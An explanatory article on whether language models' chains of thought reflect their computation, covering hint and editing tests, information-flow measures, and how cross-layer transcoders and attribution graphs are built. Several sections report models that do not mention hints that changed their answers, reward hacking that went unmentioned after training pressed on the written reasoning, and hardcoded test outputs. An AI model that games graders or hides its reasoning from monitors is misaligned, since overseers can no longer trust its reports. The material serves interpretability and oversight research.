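# Attribution graphs as evidence for whether a language model's written reasoning matches its computation

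## What it means for a written rationale to match the computation

Large language models can write an account of how they reached an answer. This *written rationale* can come before or after the answer. A rationale that comes first, so that the model can read it as it continues writing, is a *chain of thought*. Models solve many problems better with a chain of thought, and developers now train "reasoning models" to write very long ones. People also read these chains, or have another model read them, to check whether an answer rests on sound reasoning, a guess or something worse.

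That second use depends on how the text relates to the computation behind the answer. The network produces both the text and the answer, and it can write a tidy derivation that it didn't use to reach the answer. Researchers can now compare the text with the computation using attribution graphs, which are diagrams of how a model's internal parts contributed to one output token. But they first need to define what counts as a match. They have also already learned a good deal from tests that use the text alone.

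### The parts of a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer handles text as *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. It predicts the next token in a single run, called a *forward pass*, over the text so far.

During the pass the network keeps a long vector of numbers for each token position. This vector is the *residual stream*. It starts out as a representation of the token alone, and each layer of the network adds something to it. A layer has two parts. *Attention* moves information from earlier positions to later ones, so that the vector at the word "it" can pick up something about a noun twenty words back. The *MLP layer* (short for multilayer perceptron) works on each position separately, taking in the vector there and adding a new one to it. Leaving out some rescaling, the update at one position is

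x′ = x + attention(x, earlier positions)

x″ = x′ + MLP(x′)

The final vector is therefore a sum of contributions from all the layers, so it makes sense to ask how much each part contributed.

The model uses the final vector at the last position to compute a score, called a *logit*, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits z into probabilities, p(i) = exp(zᵢ) / Σ exp(zⱼ). The software uses these probabilities to pick a token, appends it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text.

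This loop lets a chain of thought extend the model's computation beyond a single pass. Each pass has a fixed number of layers, which limits how many steps can build on one another. Once the model has written that 24% of 30% is 7.2%, the figure is part of the input and later passes can start from it. But when the model writes its answer, it can still attend to the question as well as the chain. It can also attend to the vectors that the network computed at every earlier position, which readers don't see. So the answer may draw on the written steps, directly on the question, or on both, and the transcript can look the same in each case.

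### Faithful, plausible and correct

*Faithfulness* is the degree to which a written rationale reflects the computation that produced the answer. *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023) adopts a similar definition from Jacovi and Goldberg (2020): a faithful explanation "accurately represents the reasoning process behind the model's prediction". Faithfulness differs from plausibility, which is how convincing a reader finds the rationale, and from correctness, which is whether the steps and the conclusion are true.

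Suppose a model is asked "What is 17 × 6?" and the prompt also contains a stray answer key with the entry 102. The model writes that 10 × 6 is 60, that 7 × 6 is 42, and that the sum is 102. If the network copied 102 from the key, and would have answered 112 if the key had said 112, the rationale is correct but unfaithful. Now suppose a model is asked whether 2100 will be a leap year. It writes that 2100 is divisible by four, that years divisible by four are leap years, and that the answer is yes. The answer is wrong, because a century year must be divisible by 400. If the network did check for divisibility by four and based its answer on that, the rationale is still faithful, and it is useful because it shows where the error lies.

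*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, by Barez, Wu and colleagues, also requires a faithful rationale to be procedurally correct, so the leap-year rationale would fail its standard. Separating faithfulness from correctness seems better for checking models, because a supervisor would want an accurate record of bad reasoning.

Mismatches come in three kinds, which often occur together:

- **An unmentioned cause.** Something in the prompt moved the answer and the rationale leaves it out, like the answer key above.
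- **A claimed step that the network did not perform.** Barez and colleagues retell a case from Arcuschin and colleagues in which a model worked out the hypotenuse of a triangle as 16, then added "the hypotenuse length of 13" to the other sides and got the right perimeter. The 13 did not come from the written calculation.
- **A rationale built backwards from the answer.** The conclusion was settled first and the steps came afterwards to support it. Lanham and colleagues call this post-hoc reasoning. They note that it does not strictly rule out faithfulness, since a late account can still be accurate, but it removes the main reason to expect it.

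### Planting a hint

The simplest test is to add something to the prompt that influences the model's answer, then check whether the written rationale mentions it. In 2023 Turpin and colleagues reordered multiple-choice options so that the correct one was always in the same position. As Barez and colleagues report, GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 often followed the pattern even where it led to a wrong answer, and accuracy fell by as much as 36% on a suite of tasks. The models never mentioned the ordering in their chains of thought, and instead gave detailed arguments for the wrong options.

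Chen and colleagues repeated the exercise on reasoning models in 2025, with six kinds of hint. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) summarises their main results. When a hint had changed the answer, the chain mentioned it 25% of the time for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1. The unfaithful chains were longer than the faithful ones, so greater length does not indicate faithfulness. When reinforcement learning (training by reward) had increased a model's use of hints, the chains mentioned them less than 2% of the time.

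Young then ran a much larger version on 12 open-weight models. Each model answered each of 498 questions once without a hint and once with each of six hints, all pointing to the same wrong option. Young counted a hint as influential only if the answer changed to the hinted one, which happened 10,276 times. The faithfulness rate, the share of those cases in which the chain acknowledges the hint, ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale and had almost no relation to model size. It depended heavily on the kind of hint. Chains acknowledged a leaked answer key in 79.4% of cases, but a remark that the model had given this answer before in only 35.5%.

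These percentages are less reliable than they look because they depend on how the cases are scored. Young scored the same cases in two ways. Using Claude Sonnet 4 as a judge gave an overall rate of 69.7%, while a keyword search backed by a panel of three other models gave 82.6%. For hints that appealed to a professor's opinion, the rates were 53.9% and 97.3%. For DeepSeek-R1, Chen reports 39%, and Young reports 74.8% and 94.8%. Young attributes the gap with Chen to more explicit hints, possible updates to the model and a broader definition of acknowledgment. A mention of the professor is easy to detect, but whether the chain presents the professor as the reason for the answer is a judgment on which scorers differ.

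It also matters whether one reads the chain of thought or the final answer. By a rough keyword count, the hint appeared in about 87.5% of the chains in Young's data but in only 28.6% of the final answers shown to users. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and zero.

### Editing the chain

A hint test requires the experimenter to plant a cause. Lanham and colleagues tested more generally whether a model's answer depends on its chain of thought at all. They sampled 100 chains from a 175-billion-parameter model for each problem in eight multiple-choice tasks, then cut each chain off after every sentence and had the model answer from there. If the answer stays the same from the first sentence onward, the later sentences did not produce it.

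The result depended heavily on the task. The chain changed the answer less than 10% of the time on three sets of school-level science questions, but more than 60% of the time on AQuA, a set of algebra word problems. The tasks ranked in almost the same order in a second experiment, which inserted a mistake into one sentence of the chain and let the model continue from there. The model's reliance on the chain also didn't match how much the chain improved accuracy. On the logic test LogiQA, the chain raised accuracy by about one point, but the model relied on it more there than on any other task except AQuA.

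Two further edits tested whether the chain of thought helped in hidden ways. Replacing it with a row of dots did not improve accuracy, so the extra computing time alone did not explain why chains help. Paraphrasing it left accuracy about the same, which is evidence against a code hidden in the wording. On seven of the eight tasks, a chain changed the answer of a 13-billion-parameter model more often than that of the 175-billion-parameter model, presumably because the larger model could already answer without one. The chains averaged only four sentences and came from a 2023 model, so the figures should not be applied to today's reasoning models. The dependence on difficulty probably still holds, because a model that cannot solve a problem in one pass has to do some of the work in the text.

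Inserting a mistake into a model's chain of thought can give misleading evidence about whether the model uses the chain. If the answer doesn't change, the model may have ignored the chain, or it may have read the chain and corrected the mistake without writing the correction down.

### Through the chain or around it

Jia, Benton and Easley (2026), in *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, put the matter in terms of routes. Call the prompt P, the chain C and the answer A. In a faithful trace, information goes from P to C to A. In an unfaithful one some of it goes straight from P to A. They ask three things of a chain:

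- **Sufficiency:** the chain leaves little uncertainty about the answer, so the entropy H(A | C) is low.
- **Completeness:** once the chain is given, the prompt adds almost nothing about the answer, so the conditional mutual information I(P; A | C) is close to zero.
- **Necessity:** changing the chain changes the answer.

A chain can meet one of these criteria and fail another. For example, the steps of a post-hoc derivation may fully determine the answer even though the model answers from the prompt without using them.

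Jia and colleagues measure completeness by blocking attention from the answer to the prompt and computing how much the answer's probabilities change. An alternative measure uses gradients, which show how strongly the answer responds to a small change in each token. Sensitivity to prompt tokens, as a share of the total, indicates a shortcut, while the share for chain tokens indicates reliance on the chain. They checked their measures by comparing two models on science questions with hints. Where the hint had changed the answer, four judge models classified it as acknowledged in 89.4% of the chains from Qwen3-8B and 54.3% of those from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-14B. The entropy and gradient measures ranked the two models in the same order, but the masking measure of necessity reversed it. This is a modest test because two models can be ranked in only two ways, and Jia and colleagues call their measures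 diagnostics rather than definitive causal tests.

An answer can also depend on the written chain without depending on the reasoning stated there. Blocking the answer's direct link to the prompt leaves in place the vectors at the chain's positions, which the network computed with access to the question. Those vectors can carry information that doesn't appear in the chain's words. And if the chain's first line states a copied answer, the chain can carry that answer forward whatever the later lines claim.

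These tests leave most of the question open for any single chain. A rate of 75% over thousands of cases does not identify which chains are faithful. A hint test can show that a chain left out a particular cause, but a chain that mentions the hint may be wrong about everything else, and ordinary prompts contain no planted hint to look for. Editing a chain shows how the model behaves on a different text from the one it wrote. Lanham and colleagues acknowledge that they had no separate way to understand the model's real reasoning process, so they could not check the chain against it.

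### When training changes the text

The relation between a model's written reasoning and its computation can also shift during training. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, October 2026) presents Google's approach to safety and security for its model Gemini 4 Argon. Google's safety report on the model uses an existing training run to estimate what happens when training puts pressure directly on the written reasoning. The behaviour studied was reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score by exploiting the grading instead of doing the task.

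Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) on a training run that put direct pressure on the model's reasoning. During training, hacking-related terms in the reasoning became 61% less frequent, while signs of hacking in the solutions rose by 26%. The share of hacks that the model carried out without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run where the reasoning was no longer visible, talk of hacking stayed roughly constant, which Google takes as evidence that the direct pressure caused the drop. The run under pressure was small and was not used for any production model, so the figures do not describe Gemini 4 Argon itself.

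Someone watching only the vocabulary would have concluded that the model was behaving better. If the 26% refers to the hacks themselves, silent hacks became about four times as common, while openly discussed ones fell by only about a tenth. Developers can also apply such pressure by accident. *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes cases of this at Anthropic and warns that later models whose training starts from such chains could partly inherit the obfuscation.

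Training can also make a model's written reasoning disclose more of what the model does. Jia and colleagues trained a model to repair faulty code, rewarding it for passing a set of visible tests. The model learned to hardcode the expected outputs, and under ordinary training its chains of thought almost never mentioned this. When only the chain's positions contributed to the update, the model still hardcoded the outputs but wrote out the lookup table in its reasoning.

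### Monitoring tool or explanation?

Some researchers think chains of thought are valuable for oversight even though they are imperfect. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o read the chains of thought of OpenAI's stronger o3-mini during coding tasks. They found that this could be far more effective at catching reward hacking than monitoring actions and outputs alone. On this view, text that correlates with misbehaviour often enough to raise an alarm is sufficient for monitoring, even if it is not a transcript of the computation.

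Barez and colleagues object to treating chains of thought as explanations, a practice they find widespread. They estimate that 244 of 1,000 recent papers using chains of thought presented them as a way to interpret the model, including 16 of the 42 papers on medical AI. They support keeping chains of thought as a means of communication. But a doctor who relies on a rationale needs it to be accurate for the patient at hand, and knowing that rationales are accurate on average helps little with that.

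The two positions are closer than their titles suggest, because one concerns using written reasoning to explain a model's answer and the other concerns using it to monitor for problems. Some of the hint results fit both. In Cornish and Rogers's study of 445 logic puzzles, which Young summarises, DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged harmful hints 94.6% of the time and helpful ones less than 2% of the time. That is encouraging for monitoring, but it means the written reasoning can't be relied on as an explanation. The main weakness of the monitoring view is that a monitor that works on today's model may fail after further training, as it would have in Google's run, and reading the chains would not reveal the failure.

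### Evidence from outside and inside the model

The kinds of evidence described so far require different levels of access to the model. *Black-box* evidence uses only input and output text. It includes hint tests, as well as edits to the chain of thought when the experimenter can make the model continue from the altered text. *Grey-box* evidence adds numbers from the running model, such as answer probabilities or gradients, without interpreting what happens between input and output. The label is loose, since gradients require the model's weights. *White-box* evidence comes from reading the internal activations, trying to establish what they represent, and sometimes altering them to see what changes.

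The grades can support one another. Ye, Loffgren and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, corrupt individual steps of a chain, cut off everything after the corruption, and read the network's hidden states at several depths. The corruption shows whether a step influenced the answer, and the hidden states show how the internal representation developed. Human-labelled benchmarks of unfaithful chains offer another point of comparison. Access to the hidden states is not enough to test a claim such as "the network multiplied 7 by 6 here", because the residual stream at one position is a list of thousands of unlabelled numbers. Someone has to translate those numbers into units that a person can name before comparing them with a written step.

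## Building a readable stand-in for the model

The MLP layers already contain units called *neurons*, but these are poorly suited to this job because one neuron often responds to several unrelated concepts. In its simplest form, an MLP multiplies its input vector by a matrix to get several thousand numbers, sets the negative ones to zero, and multiplies the result by a second matrix. Each number in the middle is the activation of one neuron. When a neuron responds to several concepts, researchers can't tell from its activation alone which of them is present, so they can't reliably follow the computation neuron by neuron.

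### Superposition

One explanation is *superposition*. According to *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025), the paper that set out Anthropic's method for attribution graphs, a model has more concepts to represent than it has neurons, so it spreads each concept over many neurons.

For example, four neurons form six different pairs, so a network could represent six concepts with four neurons by using one pair for each concept. Each neuron would then respond to three concepts, and identifying the one present would require knowing which two neurons were active. This works as long as few concepts are active at once. If all four neurons are active, the concepts present could be those assigned to pairs 1–2 and 3–4, or those assigned to 1–3 and 2–4.

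Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, found no neuron devoted to the colour red when Google's open model Gemma 3 4B had to translate the Russian word for "red". Instead, three neurons in one layer became active, and all three also responded to other things.

### From describing a layer to imitating it

A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) is one way to undo the mixing. Researchers train it to turn an activation vector into a much longer list of numbers, nearly all of them zero, and then rebuild the same vector from that list. Each entry in the list is a *feature*, a learned unit that is active on few inputs and often corresponds to a concept a person can name.

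An SAE describes what a vector contains at one point in the network, but not how the next MLP uses that content. Suppose a researcher has SAEs for an MLP's input and output, and wants to know how an input feature for Polish surnames affects some output feature. The effect passes through the MLP's neurons, and a typical SAE feature involves a great many of them. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024) point out in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* that the size of the effect also changes from one input to the next. The researcher can establish that the surname feature mattered in one sentence without learning whether it matters in general, or whether English surnames would have had the same effect.

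A *transcoder* avoids the problem by standing in for the MLP. Researchers train it to predict the MLP's output from the MLP's input, using sparse features in between. Each feature has an encoder vector, which determines how strongly the feature responds to the input, and a decoder vector, which the transcoder adds to its output in proportion to that response. At a single token position, and leaving out the rescaling between layers, the direct effect of a feature s on a feature t in a later layer is

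effect of s on t = (activation of s) × (decoder vector of s · encoder vector of t)

The dot product on the right depends only on trained weights, so it is the same for every prompt. If the product is 0.5 and s has an activation of 4, then s adds 2 to the input of t, and this calculation doesn't involve any neurons.

Transcoder features do not seem to be harder to read than SAE features. Dunefsky and colleagues examined 50 random features from a transcoder and 50 from an SAE, both trained on the small open model Pythia-410M, without knowing which were which. They could interpret 41 of the transcoder features and 38 of the SAE features. *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability* (Paulo et al., 2025) later reported an advantage for "skip transcoders", which add a linear path from input to output.

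### The cross-layer transcoder

A transcoder that imitates one MLP is a *per-layer transcoder*. Researchers can train one for every layer, but similar features then appear in many layers. In many models the norm of the residual stream grows from layer to layer, so the model has to keep amplifying a piece of information so that later layers can use it. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", Ameisen and colleagues found a chain of Copenhagen features in successive layers, each activating the next.

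Their *cross-layer transcoder* (CLT) lets one feature do the work of such a chain. A feature still takes its input at one layer, but it contributes to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. For layer ℓ, the encoder equation is

a(ℓ) = JumpReLU(E(ℓ) x(ℓ))

Here x(ℓ) is the residual stream going into the MLP, E(ℓ) is the encoder matrix, with one row for each feature, and a(ℓ) is the list of feature activations. The JumpReLU function leaves a number unchanged if it is above a learned threshold and sets it to zero otherwise. The decoder equation is

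ŷ(ℓ) = D(1→ℓ) a(1) + D(2→ℓ) a(2) + … + D(ℓ→ℓ) a(ℓ)

where ŷ(ℓ) is the CLT's estimate of the MLP output at layer ℓ, and D(k→ℓ) is the matrix of decoder vectors through which the features of layer k contribute to layer ℓ. A per-layer transcoder keeps only the last term.

Training adjusts all the encoders and decoders together to make the sum of two quantities small. The first is the reconstruction loss, which compares the estimate with the real MLP output y(ℓ) and adds up the squared differences over all L layers:

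reconstruction loss = Σ over ℓ of ‖ŷ(ℓ) − y(ℓ)‖²

The second is the sparsity penalty, a sum over every layer ℓ and every one of the N features i in that layer:

sparsity penalty = λ Σ over ℓ and i of tanh(c · ‖d(ℓ,i)‖ · a(ℓ,i))

Here a(ℓ,i) is the activation of feature i, and d(ℓ,i) is all of that feature's decoder vectors joined into one vector. Its length, ‖d(ℓ,i)‖, measures how much the feature contributes per unit of activation. Without this factor, training could lower the penalty by shrinking the activations and enlarging the decoders. The researchers choose the constants λ and c. Because tanh starts at 0 and levels off at 1, a strongly active feature adds about λ to the penalty however strong it is, so the penalty is roughly proportional to the number of active features.

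The drawback of the design is its size. For a model with L layers, it needs L(L+1)/2 decoder matrices instead of L, so a 16-layer model requires 136 instead of 16.

### How close the imitation comes

Replacing every MLP output with the CLT's estimate, while leaving attention unchanged, gives a *replacement model*. Ameisen and colleagues trained CLTs of several sizes on a small 18-layer research model and on Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial Anthropic model. The largest CLT for the 18-layer model had 10 million features, a normalised reconstruction error of about 11.5%, and an average of 88 active features per token. The largest for Haiku had 30 million features, an error of 21.7%, and an average of 235 active features per token. In both cases, fewer than one feature in 100,000 was active on a typical token, which makes it practical to inspect the active features.

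The 18-layer replacement model chose the same most likely next token as the original model in 50% of cases. Ameisen and colleagues tested it on randomly sampled passages from the Pile, a public text collection, with the books removed. To filter out easy tokens, they kept only those that the original model predicted correctly but with less than 80% confidence. The 50% figure therefore doesn't measure how often the two models agree on ordinary text, where many tokens are easy.

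The replacement model still picks the same next token as the original too rarely to stand in for it over a whole chain of thought. After a few different tokens, it would be writing a different chain. Small errors also build up within a single forward pass, because each layer of the cross-layer transcoder (CLT) receives activations reconstructed by earlier layers instead of the real ones it was trained on.

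### Making the outputs match exactly

Ameisen and colleagues build a *local replacement model* to study one prompt. They run the original model on the prompt and record what happens, then make two changes to the replacement model.

First, they add an error term at every layer and token position. It is the difference between the real MLP output and the CLT's estimate:

e(ℓ) = y(ℓ) − ŷ(ℓ)

Second, they freeze the attention patterns and the normalisation denominators at their values from the original run. The attention patterns set how much each position draws on each earlier one, and the denominators are the numbers the network divides vectors by to keep their scale under control.

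The two models' outputs now have to match. Both models start with the same token vectors. At the first layer, the frozen attention pattern moves the same information as in the original, so the MLP's input is the same. The CLT's estimate plus the error term is ŷ(1) + (y(1) − ŷ(1)), which equals y(1), the real MLP output. The second layer therefore starts from the same residual stream as in the original, and the same argument applies to every later layer, up to the logits.

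Freezing also makes the model much simpler to analyse, because the only nonlinear step left is the threshold inside each feature. The input to any feature is then a sum of contributions from tokens, earlier features and error terms, which an attribution graph displays. However, because the attention patterns are frozen, the graph does not show how the model computes them. In 2026, Neuronpedia, a website that hosts interpretability tools, added a tool from the OpenMOSS group that extends the graphs to attention.

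### The same output by different means

An exact match in outputs is not evidence that the mechanisms match, because any transcoder would produce one once the error terms are added. If every feature were zero, the error terms would equal the real MLP outputs and the logits would still be correct. A good transcoder leaves less to the error terms, but this doesn't prove that the mechanisms match either. *Mechanistic faithfulness* is the degree to which a replacement model works by the same mechanisms as the model it imitates. It is a property of the research tool and is separate from the faithfulness of the written rationale.

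*A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* (Olah, 2025), an informal note, gives a small example. The original model returns the absolute value of each number in a list, handling each number separately. Olah trained a transcoder to imitate it on random lists, but repeatedly included one list with 1 in the first three places and 0 elsewhere. The transcoder learned a feature for that whole list, because training penalizes one active feature less than three. The transcoder's output for that list is correct. But if the first number changes from 1 to 0, the feature weakens and its contribution to all three outputs falls, while in the original model only the first output changes. Olah thinks an SAE carries less of this risk because it only has to describe the activations, not how the network computed them.

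Cross-layer transcoders (CLTs) can also miss intermediate steps that the model computes, which matters a good deal for checking written reasoning. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* describes a hand-built two-layer network that checks whether exactly one of a and b is true and exactly one of c and d is true. The first layer checks each pair and the second combines the results. A CLT trained on all 16 possible inputs reproduced both layers perfectly, but with enough pressure towards sparsity it had no active features in the second layer. Its first-layer features wrote the final answer directly, like a lookup table, though cutting the connection between the layers in the real network destroys the answer.

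The sparsity penalty helps to explain this. If a feature has one decoder vector of length 1, giving it a second of length 1, for another layer, raises the combined length to √2 (about 1.41). Activating a second feature to do the same work would raise the total to 2. The penalty is therefore smaller when an early feature writes a later layer's result than when the intermediate step is represented.

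The evidence from real language models is less direct, since nobody knows their true circuits. In a CLT for GPT-2 small, the first layer often had more than three times as many active features as later layers, while comparably trained per-layer transcoders had similar numbers in every layer. In Gemma 2 2B, nearly all of the CLT features' direct contribution to the top output came from the first two layers. A reader who had trained CLTs on Qwen 3 replied that penalizing each layer's decoder separately made little difference to how active features were spread across the layers, so the form of the penalty may not be the whole cause.

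If a chain of thought states an intermediate result and the CLT graph has no feature for it, either the model skipped the step or the transcoder failed to capture it. Interventions on the real model can help distinguish these cases. An easier first check is to trace the same prompt with per-layer transcoders, where they exist.

### Are learned features better than neurons?

Ameisen and colleagues found that CLTs outperformed per-layer transcoders on all their measures of feature quality, and that both did much better than neurons with the weak activations set to zero. Shabalin and Piotrowski have since challenged the comparison with neurons. They reproduced the result for plain neurons, but then trained a single linear correction on the output of the most active ones. With that correction, the neurons matched the original model's predictions better than transcoders did, but still reconstructed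 the MLP outputs less accurately.

Many transcoder features are also near copies of single neurons. In transcoders for the Gemma 3 models, such features accounted for 58% to 83% of all feature activity in late layers. The other features were unstable across training runs. Shabalin and Piotrowski trained two transcoders that differed only in their random starting values. Each had a million features, but only about 22,000 appeared in both. That is close to 20,480, the number of neurons in the layer if each one counts twice, once for positive and once for negative activations.

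This weakens the case for reading a concept into every node of a graph, but it doesn't make transcoders redundant. For a set of common two-word phrases, the best transcoder feature responded to the phrase in 75.6% of cases, while the best neuron almost never did. In the "red" example, transcoder features each combined two to four neurons and matched the colour more cleanly. Neurons look most competitive in late layers. For narrow concepts and early layers, learned features still seem safer, though a different training run might have produced different ones.

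### Training a transcoder or using a released one

The compute needed to train a CLT rises quickly with the size of the model. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that a CLT with 2 million features for Gemma 2 2B, trained on a billion tokens, would take about 210 hours on one H100, an Nvidia data-centre chip. For Gemma 2 9B, with 5 million features and 3 billion tokens, they estimate 3,844 hours, about 18 times as long.

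In *CLT-Forge*, Draye, Palit and colleagues (2026) used their open-source library to train a CLT for Llama 3.2 1B on 300 million tokens, with 65,536 features in each of 16 layers. Training took 17 hours on eight H100s, or 136 chip-hours. By the equations above, a CLT of that size has around 20 billion parameters, while the model whose MLPs it imitates has about one billion.

Storage can be as much of an obstacle as computing time, because training needs the activations of every layer. The activations for that run would have taken up about 20 terabytes, but Draye and colleagues cut this to around 4 by storing them at lower precision and compressing them. Lindsey, Nanda, McGrath and colleagues estimate that a billion tokens would need more than 130 terabytes, and suggest that most groups keep a small buffer of activations and refill it during training.

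Per-layer transcoders are easier to train than cross-layer transcoders (CLTs) because each layer can be trained separately. The joint report found that CLTs generally did better on GPT-2, even with the same number of parameters, but that per-layer transcoders were not dramatically worse. Skip transcoders reduced the reconstruction error without improving the graphs much. Ameisen and colleagues also found that CLTs did better than per-layer transcoders, or about as well, with the same amount of training compute.

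Most researchers can avoid training transcoders by choosing a model that already has them. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced a free library for building attribution graphs, built by Anthropic fellows, with a browser interface on Neuronpedia. The library's PyPI page, *circuit-tracer*, lists transcoders for five model families as of version 0.5.0. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) describes Google's set for Gemma 3, which includes CLTs for only the two smallest models.

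| Model | Per-layer transcoders | Cross-layer transcoders |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 | 2B | 2B, with 426,000 or 2.5 million features |
| Gemma 3 | 270M, 1B, 4B, 12B, 27B | 270M, 1B |
| Llama 3.2 | 1B | 1B |
| Qwen 3 | 0.6B, 1.7B, 4B, 8B, 14B | None listed |
| GPT-OSS | None listed | 20B |

Qwen 3 and GPT-OSS are the most useful entries for work on chains of thought because they are reasoning models. The list doesn't include both kinds of transcoder for either family, so comparing the two kinds currently requires Gemma or Llama. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (August 2026) still described open CLTs as scarce. Neuronpedia lists SAEs for some newer models, including Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.5. These can show what the model represents but do not replace its MLPs.

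A released transcoder also fits only the weights it was trained on. Further training can change the model's mechanisms while the transcoder stays the same, so researchers need to recheck the reconstruction error before relying on the graphs. Singhal and Kumar use this mismatch in *Believe it or Not*. They trained Gemma 3 1B to exploit hints without mentioning them, then applied the original model's CLTs to the altered model to look for anomalies.

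## Computing and pruning an attribution graph

An *attribution graph* is a network of nodes joined by weighted edges that shows how tokens, features and error terms in the local replacement model contribute to an output token for one prompt. The full graph is far too large to read, so researchers calculate how much each node influences the output, remove the weakest nodes and edges, and then label and group the rest.

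### Choosing a prompt and a target token

The *target token* is the output token that the graph explains, and the prompt is all the text before it. To examine a step in a chain of thought, a researcher can use the question and the chain up to that step as the prompt, and the next token as the target. This is easier when the result fits into one token, because a result spread over several tokens needs a graph for each. Ameisen and colleagues introduce the method with an acronym that their 18-layer model completes. Given "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", the model continues with "DAG", a single token in its vocabulary.

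The open library for building these graphs, *circuit-tracer* (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025), starts from the ten most likely next tokens, or from fewer if fewer are enough to cover 95% of the probability. It can also trace the difference between two logits, which cancels out anything that raises both equally. This helps when asking, for example, why the model wrote the number 95 rather than 98.

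The researcher runs the model on the prompt, records which features are active at each position, and leaves inactive features out of the graph. This keeps the graph small, but it can omit features whose inactivity matters. Ameisen and colleagues mention "can't answer" features in Claude 3.5 Haiku that familiar names suppress. A standard graph of the model's answer about a famous person would not show those features, even though the model might have declined to answer if they had been active.

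### The four kinds of node

- **Embedding nodes** stand for the prompt's tokens, one node per token.
- **Feature nodes** stand for active features. A feature that is active at two positions gets two nodes.
- **Error nodes** stand for the part of an MLP output, at one layer and position, that the transcoder failed to reproduce.
- **Output nodes** stand for the logits of the candidate next tokens.

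Edges run from embedding, feature and error nodes to feature and output nodes. No edge leads into an error node, because its value is fixed at what was recorded in the original run, so a path traced backward ends there. In an extreme case, Haiku refused a request, written in scrambled spelling, for malware. Ameisen and colleagues could not trace where the refusal came from, because nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes.

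Some researchers leave error nodes out. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026), for example, defines its graphs with only tokens, features and logits. This makes the graphs tidier but hides how much of the computation the transcoders missed.

### Computing the edges

The weight of the edge from a source s to a target t is

edge(s→t) = a(s) × w(s→t)

where a(s) is the activation of the source. The effective linear weight w(s→t) is the amount that each unit of this activation adds to the target's input. When the source has one decoder vector and reaches the target only along the residual stream, this weight is just the dot product of the source's decoder and the target's encoder, leaving aside rescaling. The general formula also has to allow for cross-layer features, which have several decoder vectors, and for attention, which carries information between positions:

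w(s→t) = Σ over ℓ from ℓ(s) to ℓ(t) − 1 of dec(s,ℓ)ᵀ J(ℓ) enc(t)

Here ℓ(s) and ℓ(t) are the layers of the two features, dec(s,ℓ) is the decoder vector through which s contributes to the MLP output at layer ℓ, and enc(t) is the encoder vector of t. J(ℓ) is a *Jacobian*, a table of derivatives relating each number in the residual stream at the source's position, after layer ℓ, to each number in the residual stream where the target reads it. The attention patterns, normalisation denominators and MLP outputs stay fixed at their recorded values.

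With those parts frozen, J(ℓ) is a sum over all the routes that information can take from the source's position to the target's. Each step of a route either follows the residual stream, which leaves the vector unchanged, or passes through an attention head, which multiplies the vector by a fixed matrix and by the attention weight between the two positions. The graph therefore includes the information that attention moved. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) extends the graphs to explain why the model attended to one position and not another.

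Because the MLP outputs are frozen, an edge measures only the direct effect of a source node s on a target node t. If s affects t by activating a third feature, that effect appears as a path of two edges.

The other edges use the same formula with different vectors. Edges from a token replace the activation times the decoder with the token's embedding vector, and edges from an error node replace it with the error vector. Edges into an output node replace the encoder with the direction the model uses to compute the output token's logit.

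Computing all the edges into a target node together is faster than computing millions of edges one pair at a time. This takes one *backward pass*, the procedure that training uses to compute derivatives. The pass starts at the target's input and works back through the network, producing J(ℓ) enc(t) for every earlier layer and position. Multiplying these vectors by the decoders and activations of the earlier features gives the edges. A graph with 2,000 active features therefore takes about 2,000 backward passes, and software can run many of them together.

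Hanna and colleagues contrast this with earlier methods for circuits built from SAE features. One method switched off each feature in turn and reran the model, which was slow, while another estimated the effects from gradients, which was faster but less accurate. The edges of an attribution graph are exact, but only for the local replacement model.

All the edges into a feature add up to its *preactivation*, the number that the feature compares with its threshold:

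preactivation of t = Σ over s of edge(s→t)

### A small example

Suppose a feature T receives 2.0 from a token U, 1.5 from a token V and −0.5 from an error node. T's preactivation is 2.0 + 1.5 − 0.5 = 3.0. If this is above T's threshold, its activation is also 3.0.

To compare the inputs, Ameisen and colleagues divide the absolute value of each input by the sum of the absolute values. The sum here is 2.0 + 1.5 + 0.5 = 4.0, so U has a share of 0.5, V has 0.375 and the error node has 0.125. Using absolute values keeps the shares between 0 and 1. If the signs were kept, inputs of 10 and −9.9 would have shares of 100 and −99. However, the shares no longer show whether an input pushed T up or down. The error node pushed T down, but a reader can see this only from the original edge weights.

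Suppose that an output node Y gets 60% of its input from T and 40% directly from U. Shares multiply along a path, so U's influence on Y through T is 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3. Its direct influence is 0.4, so its total influence is 0.7.

| Node | Direct influence on Y | Influence through T | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token U | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| Token V | 0 | 0.225 | 0.225 |
| Error node | 0 | 0.075 | 0.075 |
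| Feature T | 0.6 | – | 0.6 |

The totals for U, V and the error node add up to 1, because every path back from Y ends at one of them. T's influence is already counted in these totals, because T only transmits influence from its inputs.

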